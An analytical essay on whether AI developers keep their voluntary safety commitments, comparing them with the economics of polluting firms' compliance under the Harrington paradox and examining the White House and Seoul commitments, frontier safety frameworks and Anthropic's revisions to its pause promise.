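# Whether AI developers keep their voluntary safety commitments, and whether the Harrington paradox explains it

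## The Harrington paradox and the promises AI developers have made

The Harrington paradox is the claim in environmental economics that firms obey pollution rules more than one would expect given rare inspections and light fines. It is named after the economist Winston Harrington, who described the pattern in 1988. Economists have since argued about what causes the pattern, and some doubt that it exists.

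Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence seem to be in a similar position. Since 2023 they have published voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises about safety practice that no law required. For instance, they have promised to test models for dangerous abilities and to hold back models that turn out to be too risky. A company that broke such a promise usually faced no inspector or fine. There is a paradox to explain only if AI developers keep these promises anyway, in which case the explanations that economists worked out for factories may apply to them too.

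### Becker's rule and Harrington's puzzle

Compliance can only be surprising if there was a reason to expect something else. Here the expectation comes from Gary Becker, who in 1968 analysed law-breaking as an economic choice in which a fine is one more cost of doing business. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, puts the resulting rule in one line. A firm that cares only about profit, and is indifferent to risk, will comply if and only if

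c ≤ p × F

Here c is the compliance cost, which is whatever the firm gives up by following the rule, including time and revenue. The probability that someone finds and punishes a breach is p, the fine is F, and the expected penalty is pF.

Suppose a filter costs a factory $100,000 a year, the chance of punishment for running without it is 1 in 20, and the fine is $200,000. The expected penalty is $10,000, so the factory saves an average of $90,000 a year by polluting, and under Becker's rule it pollutes. A neighbouring plant that could meet the same standard for $8,000 would comply. Across an industry, the compliance rate should equal the share of firms whose compliance costs fall below the expected penalty, so high compliance under weak enforcement is not a puzzle if complying is cheap.

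Firms often also choose how far to exceed a limit. Heyes shows that once a firm has decided to exceed it, the only thing about the penalty that matters is how much it increases if the firm goes a little further. If a company faces no greater penalty for a report that is six months late than for one that is a day late, it has no reason to hurry once the deadline has passed.

A regulator could in theory raise F until everybody complied, but in practice fines have ceilings. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) note in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* that many US states cap the fine for an environmental violation, for example at $5,000 a day.

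Harrington opened his 1988 paper by observing that regulators in the United States seldom inspected most sources of pollution and seldom imposed penalties, even for violations they knew about. Observers nonetheless believed that the sources complied most of the time. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) states the puzzle more sharply: even for a violator the Environmental Protection Agency did pursue, the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying.

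In an average year, Connecticut issued notices for 800 violations and imposed a penalty in 21 of those cases, Heyes reports from Harrington's figures. The average penalty was $221, which comes to less than $6 per known violation when spread over all 800. That is probably less than any piece of pollution equipment costs, and firms whose violations went unnoticed paid nothing.

Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman gave the puzzle its name, the Harrington paradox, in 1999. Three explanations have had the most attention:

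- Harrington's own was targeted inspection: if a regulator inspects firms with a bad record more often and punishes them harder, a firm may comply now to earn gentler treatment later.
- Livernois and McKenna pointed to self-reporting leniency, on the reasoning that when owning up costs less than detection, firms will disclose and repair breaches that a heavier fine would have led them to hide.
- Other economists appealed to intrinsic motivation, a reason to comply that would remain if nobody were watching and nothing were gained by it.

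Cason and Gangadharan mention two rival explanations for why firms comply: to protect their reputation, and to encourage regulators to set stricter standards, which would raise their competitors' costs.

### What the companies promised

The first large set of AI promises came out of the White House. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September. Apple followed in July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

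The signatories promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They agreed to share information about risks with governments and each other, reward people who report flaws, and protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who steals them can use to run it). They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

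Some of the promises are fairly definite. In the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". An outsider can check whether a report exists, and developers now routinely publish such reports as system cards or model cards. But nobody defined "significant", and the promise covers only models more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced one. The version the July signatories agreed to was even looser. It covered only models beyond the whole industry's frontier at the time, which meant beyond GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under either version, a company could release a smaller, cheaper model without a report.

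Other parts are much vaguer. The companies also "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, which almost any company could claim to have done. Wang and colleagues found that the commitments as written gave no clear test of whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score the companies. The government also didn't set up any way to monitor the promises. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, and the promises remained in place after the next administration rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

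The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The UK government listed sixteen signatories, nine of which had also signed at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six of the other seven were from outside the United States: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. The seventh was Elon Musk's xAI. Four more companies joined later.

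The promises made at Seoul were more demanding, at least on paper. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it couldn't keep a model below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The quotation is from the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

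That is a very strong promise, and a company that kept it could lose an entire product. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. The signatories also agreed that they could change their approaches if they announced the changes and gave reasons.

The Seoul signatories promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer explains how it will assess severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do about them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published a framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia,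 OpenAI and xAI.

Most of the frameworks work the same way. The company names an ability that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes a level of that ability as a threshold. It tests its models against the threshold, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches it, the company must add safeguards against theft of the weights and misuse by customers. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company halts release or development. The frameworks differ most on this last step. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting development in eight, and arrangements for updating the framework in all twelve.

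The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how a firm-sounding rule can depend on one vague word. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives meaningful help to a person with only basic relevant training who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". OpenAI itself decides what counts as sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. An outsider could catch OpenAI releasing a High model with no safeguards, but would find it much harder to catch the company releasing one with mediocre safeguards.

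### A standard the company can rewrite

In pollution law, the government sets the limit. A factory can lobby against it or fight it in court, but while the limit stands, the factory can only comply or violate it. An AI developer with a voluntary framework can also change the framework.

Anthropic has used this option openly. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with a substantially different one. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of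 those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, chiefly when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the world may end up less safe. That may well be right, but any firm facing a burdensome promise would welcome such an argument, and an observer can't tell from the argument alone whether the company is acting out of concern for safety or for its own convenience. The July text was the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth of 2026. Anthropic's board must approve any change, in consultation with a separate trust, and the company publishes each new version with a log of the changes.

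OpenAI calls its framework a living document in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting that framework after a model called Astra came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. Such a rewrite could be a sensible response to new information or a way of moving the threshold. Only a comparison of the old and new texts will show which it is.

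Becker's rule extends easily to promises that a company can rewrite. Let r be the loss a company suffers from rewriting a promise, through embarrassment, lost trust or angry employees. A profit-maximizing company will keep the promise only if c is no greater than p × F and no greater than r. The company also has considerable control over c, because it writes the promise and can promise what it was going to do anyway. Perfect compliance with such promises would be no more puzzling than the plant that cleaned up for $8,000.

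The law has begun to limit this freedom. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though they still decide most of its content. Both big developers also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary commitments. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document on its legal obligations and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them.

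Whether the Harrington paradox applies to AI developers depends on three questions, taken in order. The first is whether compliance is high, measured against the text in force when the company acted. The second is whether external checking is weak, where external checking means any examination by someone the developer doesn't control, including journalists and watchdogs as well as regulators. If these outsiders catch most breaches and customers care, the expected penalty isn't small and Becker's rule may be enough to explain compliance. The third is whether compliance is costly. A system card that the marketing department wanted anyway costs almost nothing, but the new monitoring at OpenAI, which Constantin reports takes about 20% in extra computing, clearly costs something. There is something left for targeted inspection, leniency or conscience to explain only if the answer to all three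 questions is yes.

Economists who studied pollution had been modeling the Harrington paradox for about sixteen years when Nyborg and Telle objected, in *A dissolving paradox*, that nobody had documented it well.

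## Do polluting firms really comply more than penalties would predict?

In their 2004 objection, Nyborg and Telle listed nine papers that built on Harrington's theory or offered another one, but they found very little evidence that firms complied as well as these theories assumed. If firms in fact break the rules whenever doing so saves them money, there is no extra compliance to explain, and Becker's rule is enough.

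### How a belief became a fact

Harrington wrote only that polluters were "thought to be" in compliance, and he based this on American studies from the late 1970s and early 1980s. Later economists were less cautious. By 2000 Mark Cohen was calling the paradox a "stylized fact", economists' term for a pattern so well established that any good theory should fit it.

Nyborg and Telle traced the citations used to support the paradox. Two theoretical papers, by Livernois and McKenna and by Lai and colleagues, cited the same two sources. One was a 1986 book that Harrington had co-written and used as his own main source, and it contains evidence of widespread violations. The other was a survey of environmental economics that cited Harrington and had no evidence of its own.

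Livernois and McKenna added Canadian figures showing that, between 1986 and 1989, six of nine industrial sectors met all their monthly pollution standards more than 70% of the time. Many violations could still have occurred, and the figures don't show how large they were. Two other studies from the 1990s found violation rates that were often far above 50%.

Regulators have a similar piece of folklore, which they attribute to Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. The rule is that 20% of the regulated population will always comply, 5% will try to cheat, and the other 75% will comply as long as they think the cheats will be caught. Coglianese (2023), in *Step Aside Chester Bowles*, points out that Bowles was writing about individual people, not companies, and that he put the cheats at two or three percent. In 2013 a lawyer at the Food and Drug Administration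 gave an industry audience a version with 20% cheats. According to *Building Better Compliance*, the rule was never based on systematic research.

A claim that AI developers mostly keep or mostly break their promises could spread in the same way, so it is worth checking who did the count and what it included.

### What inspectors found in Norway

Nyborg and Telle then looked at Norway, where almost any industrial pollution is illegal without a permit. A permit limits emissions and requires the firm to follow internal routines such as environmental audits. A firm that neglects the routines is in violation even if its emissions are within the limits. About half of permit holders must also send the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority a yearly report on their emissions and violations, and deliberately lying in it is a serious crime.

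The two economists had inspection records for 794 firms from 1992 to 2002, and 1,891 yearly reports from 304 firms. At first glance, the records fit the paradox very well. Inspectors visited the self-reporting firms only once every 27 months on average, and the authority considered prosecution after about 3% of inspections, yet it rarely found serious violations that lasted.

But most firms weren't complying. The authority's officers sorted what they found into no deviation, deviation and major deviation:

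| | Any violation | Major violation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, 1997–2002 | 79% | 12% |
| Firms inspected at least once, 1997–2002 | 93% | 21% |
| Firms' own yearly reports, 1992–2000 | 57% | 14% |

The inspection figures probably exaggerate the problem, because inspectors went more often to firms they suspected. The yearly reports don't have that bias, because every firm in the scheme had to file one, but firms may have left out some violations. Even so, more than half of the reports revealed a violation.

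The authority usually responded to a violation by sending a warning letter with a deadline. If the firm documented in time that it had fixed the problem, the authority normally dropped the matter. Otherwise, it could fine the firm, withdraw its permit or ask for a prosecution. It made only 5 formal accusations in 1998 and 17 in 2001, but practically every firm it accused received a criminal penalty. One manufacturer paid more than half a million euros for releasing mercury into a fjord, and a man who poured a damaging liquid into a river got 120 days in prison.

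Under this system, Becker's profit-maximizing firm has little reason to avoid a small breach before the warning letter, because the expected penalty is close to zero. After the letter, a firm that does nothing faces a credible threat of a heavy penalty, so it fixes the problem. Becker's rule therefore predicts many small or brief violations and few serious ones that persist, which is the pattern in the Norwegian records.

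Of the firms that received one of the two worst recommendations after an inspection (inspect more often, or consider prosecution), 76% received one of the two best at their next inspection. Of the firms whose yearly report revealed serious violations, only 13% did as badly in the next report.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Serious violations appeared in 14% of all the yearly reports, so a firm with a serious violation one year was about as likely as any other firm to have one the next. We'd see this if firms were frightened into compliance, but also if serious violations were accidents that happened to firms at random. The Norwegian data fit Becker's rule, but they don't prove that fear of prosecution kept serious violations short.

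Nyborg and Telle also acknowledged that they had no data on what compliance cost these firms and had assumed that the cost wasn't trivial. They argued that the lack of reliable cost data was one more reason to doubt the paradox, but it is just as much a reason to be cautious about their own explanation.

In their 2004 working paper, Nyborg and Telle write that the paradox "dissolves". In the published version, *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), they write that the pattern "seems less paradoxical" on a closer look, and that economists should treat the paradox as "a hypothesis rather than an established fact". The more cautious wording seems right, since data from one country can't rule out the paradox elsewhere.

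The study's most useful lesson for judging AI developers is to assess minor and serious breaches separately. A company breaks a promise if it publishes a system card two weeks late, and also if it releases a model above its own danger threshold without the safeguards it promised. An assessor who combines the two into a single compliance rate will learn very little about either. In Norway, most firms violated the rules, but serious violations rarely lasted. The paradox seemed to appear only when people compared the lax treatment of small breaches with the rarity of large ones.

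### Few inspections can still catch a lot

Whether a visit every 27 months is very weak enforcement depends on the violation. Nyborg and Telle imagine someone who spends five minutes a month pouring hazardous liquid into a river and leaves no trace. An inspector who comes every other year will almost certainly never catch him. But a badly maintained filter or a missing audit system is there all year. Norwegian inspectors could spend several days at a plant, interview any employee and go through the books, so a manager would have found it hard to hide years of neglect from them.

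Firms also differed widely from the average. Inspectors visited the most hazardous plants every 15 months and the least hazardous every 70 months. When they recommended closer attention to a firm, the next visit came about 240 days sooner than for other firms in the same risk class. The firm also had to pay for the inspection, which could cost up to about 25,000 euros. So for a firm that already looked suspicious, the chance of detection and the cost of attracting attention were both well above average.

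So the p in Becker's rule is the chance that a violation is detected, which for AI developers can be very different from the inspection rate. Anyone can notice a missing system card, but if a company skipped an internal test it had promised to run, outsiders may never find out unless an employee tells them. An assessor has to estimate the chance of detection separately for each kind of promise.

### What American firms do when somebody counts

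Harrington's claim was about the United States, so American data matter most for testing it. Cynthia Giles ran the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement office for eight years. She asked many people, including some who had spent their careers in environmental protection, to guess how common serious violations were. The most common guess was 5 to 10 percent, as Coglianese recounts.

The true figure is much higher. *Next Generation Compliance* (Giles, 2022) finds significant violations at 25% or more of facilities in nearly every programme that has data, and rates of 50% to 70% aren't unusual. Each year from 2013 to 2021, between 72% and 75% of the country's roughly 7,000 largest water polluters reported at least one violation of their permits, but the share reporting serious violations had been 20% to 25% for many years.

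Most compliance figures come from inspections that regulators aimed at likely offenders, so they can badly misstate how many firms comply overall. Suppose a state has 1,000 plants, inspects the 100 it trusts least and finds violations at 25 of them. The violation rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2.5%, if the other 900 all comply, to 92.5%, if none of them do. In the early 2000s the EPA tried to solve this problem by inspecting largely random samples. It found violations, whether minor or serious, at 34% of one group of hazardous-waste producers, 49% of ethylene oxide manufacturers and 61% of the cities whose sewers carry both sewage and rainwater. But random sampling proved too expensive to do regularly.

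Official records can be much more misleading than a biased sample. In the 1990s Pennsylvania told the EPA that only six of its roughly 2,000 major sources of air pollution were significant violators. That figure would put more than 99% of them free of significant violations, which would look like an extreme case of the Harrington paradox. The EPA's inspector general then reviewed 270 of the state's files and found another 64 significant violators. New York had reported no significant violators among its 2,300 major sources.

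Giles argues that regulators rely too much on enforcement and should write rules that are hard to break, so a bad compliance record helps her case. But she takes most of her numbers from the EPA, its inspector general and the polluters' own reports, and polluters have little reason to report violations they didn't commit.

She also shows that an industry's compliance can vary greatly from one rule to another. The Acid Rain Program made coal power plants monitor their emissions continuously, and fewer than 2% failed to comply. Another rule required the same industry to install modern pollution controls whenever it upgraded a plant. That rule was complicated and violations were hard to detect. The EPA or the Sierra Club sued 18 of the 25 largest coal power companies for breaking it. An AI developer might likewise keep every promise that outsiders can easily check and neglect the others. A single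 grade for the whole company would hide that difference.

### The penalty that firms have in mind

High violation rates undermine the paradox's claim that compliance is high. Its other claim is that penalties are too weak to explain whatever compliance there is, and American paper mills are a good place to test that.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills reported their discharges of two common water pollutants each month. Slightly more than 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, but 99 of the 217 (46%) violated at least once over the nine years, so the industry's compliance rate depends on the period over which it is measured.

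Regulators recorded 423 violations and issued 24 fines averaging $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation. A mill that knew only this average might reasonably have decided that compliance wasn't worth much effort.

Shimshack and Ward compared each mill's violations with the fines its regulator had recently imposed on that mill or any other in the same state. They adjusted for lasting differences between mills and for the regulator's tendency to inspect likely violators. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. The effect was nearly as strong on the other mills as on the mill that was fined. It was much weaker in the second year.

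The likely explanation is that managers have to guess p and F. When a neighbouring mill pays a fine, they learn that the regulator is serious and raise their guesses. They may also expect costs beyond the fine, such as bad publicity or a worse relationship with the regulator. The expected penalty that guides a firm's decision can therefore be much larger than the one an economist calculates from average fines, and this may fully explain some of the mills' seemingly surprising compliance.

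This result rests on only 24 fines, issued by eight of the 23 regulators in the study. A regulator that starts imposing fines may also become tougher in other ways that managers notice, and the estimated effect of the fine would then include the effect of those changes. Still, even a crude comparison of years that followed a fine with other years showed a 62% drop.

The same study found no detectable effect from formal orders and notices that cost the mill no money. In Norway, by contrast, a warning letter was usually followed by a repair. The American data included only 44 such actions, so the study may have missed a modest effect. Warnings may also work only where firms believe that something worse will follow.

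When regulators do catch a firm, the penalty is often too low to deter violations. *Profiting from Pollution* (Atkinson 2023) used the EPA's own method to estimate how much firms in Clean Air Act civil cases had saved by complying late. In 36% of the cases, the firm made money even after paying the penalty, and almost every large violation was profitable. The mining company ASARCO, for example, broke the rules at an Arizona copper smelter for a decade. It settled in 2015 for a $4.5 million penalty and $9 million of local projects, but Atkinson estimates that it ended up about $32.5 million better off than if it had obeyed the law from the start.

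ASARCO's behaviour is consistent with Becker's theory. A similar smelter that complied when it, too, could have made millions by waiting would be puzzling. Atkinson can't say how many such firms there are, because all the firms in the data had broken the law. The study is good evidence that penalties are weak, but it can't show that firms comply despite this.

### The missing number is the cost

Finding out whether those law-abiding firms exist requires measuring what compliance costs them. Shimshack's review for the EPA, *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (2007), found only a handful of recent published studies on the cost of cutting pollution. They generally put the cost of further cuts high enough that firms would be unlikely to make them without outside pressure, which lends the paradox some support. But the costs differed enormously from one plant to another, so an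 industry average is weak evidence of whether a particular firm had a reason to cheat.

Forecasts of compliance costs aren't a safe substitute for measurements. Compliance with the EPA's limits on mercury from power plants was excellent, and Giles cites a letter in which three power companies put the actual cost at less than a quarter of what the EPA had predicted. Cheap gas and better technology had lowered it. An economist who compared the predicted cost with the expected penalty might have mistaken this cheap compliance for a paradox.

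A treatment plant is expensive to build, but once it is running, staying under the limit may cost very little. This could be why the American paper mills discharged, on average, only about 35% of what their permits allowed. Or they may have kept a wide margin in case of a bad month, or for reasons that had nothing to do with penalties. We can't tell which from the discharge figures alone. The same problem arises with AI developers, because a company that already has a testing team gives up much less by testing its next model than a company without one.

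Later surveys haven't supported the paradox in its original form. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack, 2014), which reviewed research on pollution, workplace safety and taxes, comes closest to defending it. It concluded that inspections and penalties do deter firms, but that deterrence "cannot fully explain all patterns of environmental behavior". This is a much weaker claim than Harrington's, because it allows for other motives without implying that most firms obey rules they could profitably break.

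On this evidence, economists haven't established the Harrington paradox as a general fact about polluters. Serious violations are common in the United States, and firms respond strongly when they see that a regulator is willing to punish. The paradox may still hold in particular industries. The paper mills are a plausible candidate, but nobody can confirm it without knowing what compliance cost them.

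The economists who debated polluters' compliance had permits to work from, which usually state how much a plant may discharge. AI developers' promises are often vaguer, so an assessor must first decide what would count as breaking one.

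## How to decide whether a voluntary commitment has been kept

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed no more than three months between rounds of tests for dangerous abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. Few cases are this easy to judge, because the promise set a numerical limit and the company admitted missing it.

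Most promises take more work to assess. The assessor first copies the exact wording and notes the date it took effect, because companies revise their frameworks and often take old documents down. The assessor then splits the promise into parts that each have a yes-or-no answer, and writes down what evidence would settle each part. The assessor looks for the evidence and gives a verdict only after these steps, because someone who looks first may end up setting the standard to match what the company has done.

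In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, Anthropic promises to have a third party check about once a year whether it has followed its main procedures. To decide whether Anthropic kept this promise, an assessor would ask whether an outsider had done a review and whether about a year had passed since the last one. A report signed by the reviewer would settle both questions, while a sentence in a company blog post would be weaker evidence. If Anthropic published nothing, the assessor couldn't conclude anything, because Anthropic didn't promise to publish the result.

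Five verdicts cover the possible outcomes:

- Kept: the company did what the text required, by the deadline if there was one.
- Kept late: the company did it after the deadline, but the delay didn't defeat the purpose.
- Broken: the promise fell due and the company didn't do what it had promised.
- Withdrawn or rewritten: before the promise fell due, the company dropped it or changed it to require less.
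- Cannot be determined: the evidence fits both keeping the promise and breaking it.

Anthropic's three-day delay counts as "kept late". But a company that promises to test a model before release and tests it a week afterwards has broken its promise, because the public has already been exposed to the risk the test was meant to detect. A promise to act if a certain danger arises gets no verdict when the danger never arises, because nobody has learned whether the company would have kept it.

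After missing its three-month testing interval, Anthropic extended it to six months, saying the shorter interval had forced its teams to rush. Tests finished after four months would be late under the old interval but on time under the new one.

### What a score of zero means

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their promises to the White House, marking each of 30 indicators as either met or not met. They took the wording of the indicators from the White House text so that they wouldn't mark companies down for things the companies had never promised. They then had to decide what would satisfy each indicator. For instance, to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

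Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and gave a source and a quotation for every score. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The two agreed in 363 cases (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

Since the companies earned slightly more than half of the points, two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers agreed much more often than that, but they still disagreed at first about seven of the 30 indicators for the average company. A different team might well have produced noticeably different scores. The researchers also worked out some of their criteria after seeing where they disagreed. That was probably unavoidable with such vague promises, but it means they had seen some of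 the evidence before they settled those criteria.

Wang and colleagues' most important choice was to give a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. As they acknowledge, only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The score therefore measures disclosure as well as conduct. A company that protects its model weights very well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company that barely protects them.

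The method can also be too generous. A company that publishes a good policy and ignores it may get the point. Meta's work with child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Several companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models to watermark.

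There is still a good argument for scoring silence as zero. Excusing silence would reward secrecy, whereas this method lets a company raise its score by publishing more. Wang and colleagues think most companies could do so without harming their business or security. That makes the method a good way to put pressure on companies, but whether the Harrington paradox applies to AI developers depends on what they did, including in private.

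An assessor can divide the scores of zero into two groups. If a company promised to publish something and a careful search doesn't find it, the company probably broke the promise. Seven of the 30 indicators are of this kind. Rewards for people who report flaws are nearly as easy to judge, since a reward must be publicized to attract many reports. But if a company promised to do something internally, such as watching for disloyal employees, the assessor should usually change the zero to "cannot be determined".

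### Asking people who know more

Expert graders can judge how well a company did something, while a yes-or-no indicator shows only whether it was done. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven White House signatories what they had done about each commitment, got answers from six, and invited outside researchers to comment for MIT Technology Review. Wang and colleagues report that their own findings largely agree with hers, which is some reason to trust both. But experts may disagree about what good practice is, and a company's general reputation can influence how they grade a specific promise. Readers also can't reproduce an expert's judgement the way they can check a quotation.

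Employees can report on what happens inside a company, but those who speak out are rarely a random sample of the staff, and outsiders may be unable to confirm what they report. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reduced the number of people who must see the company's unredacted risk reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to a minimum of 200 employees. The company cited the sensitivity of the information and its own growth. The change means that fewer people can compare the full report with what they see at work.

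Third-party review can establish the most, because a reviewer may see internal records without being employed by the company, but what it establishes depends on the question the reviewer has to answer. The yearly review that Anthropic promised covers procedure, not outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that a safety report reached the board without asking whether the report was right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive favours a more intrusive method, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

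Companies also judge for themselves whether they have kept their commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal it had set for January 2027. The goal was to become at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. Anthropic set the goal, chose the test and judged the result, so the claim that it kept this commitment rests on its own word. But it had written down the goal, the deadline and the test in advance, which gives outsiders at least something definite to check.

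### The promise to pause

A promise is harder to judge once the company has rewritten it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause.

The old policy, Version 2.2, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't provide them immediately, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those weren't adequate, it promised to withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. It also promised to pause training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

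A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) limits the promise to delay to two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one:

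- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have.

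Neither situation includes a close race against a careless competitor, which is when pausing alone would set Anthropic back the most. The footnote made the old policy weak there too, but Anthropic still had to pause unless it invoked the exception. It has made no promise to pause in such a race under the new policy.

The revision also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to submit it to outside reviewers who publish their comments. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks its competitors create anyway, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. Much of what the revision added is easier to check than what it removed, but it is probably also much easier to keep.

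Anthropic (2026) said its old policy had relied on developments that hadn't happened. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other developers to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, there were more powerful models to worry about.

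Anthropic also complained that the federal government had been slow to act on safety, and warned that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels. It cited the research institute RAND, which had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found this kind of weakening much harder to spot.

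The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any developer's safety promises. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

Anthropic's promise to pause should be classed as "withdrawn or rewritten". "Broken" seems too strong, because the promise required a pause only if Anthropic had a model that needed safeguards it couldn't provide, and there is no public evidence that it had one in February 2026. But the critics are right that this shouldn't count in the company's favour. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it binds the company when pausing would hurt it, and Anthropic withdrew much of the promise because it expected to face that situation.

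The timing supports this reading. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed any threshold it couldn't rule out. Passing this one wouldn't have forced a pause, because it required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The next threshold would have required at least ASL-4 security, whose requirements Anthropic hadn't yet settled.

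Anthropic has since added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This is hard to assess, because a company that considers a pause and decides against it has kept its word. Then, on November 30, 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause counts as keeping a promise only if one of the two situations in the policy had arisen, because otherwise no promise required it. It may still be good evidence about the company's motives.

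### A footnote about insiders

A smaller revision came much closer to the date when the promise mattered, May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic said it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required ASL-3 whenever it couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so activating the safeguards did not go beyond what the company had promised.

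Eight days earlier, Anthropic had changed what ASL-3 security meant. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so the company had to protect its weights against theft by nearly all of its own staff. A new footnote excluded every sophisticated insider as well as anyone working for a state. It counted people as sophisticated insiders, regardless of skill, if they had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

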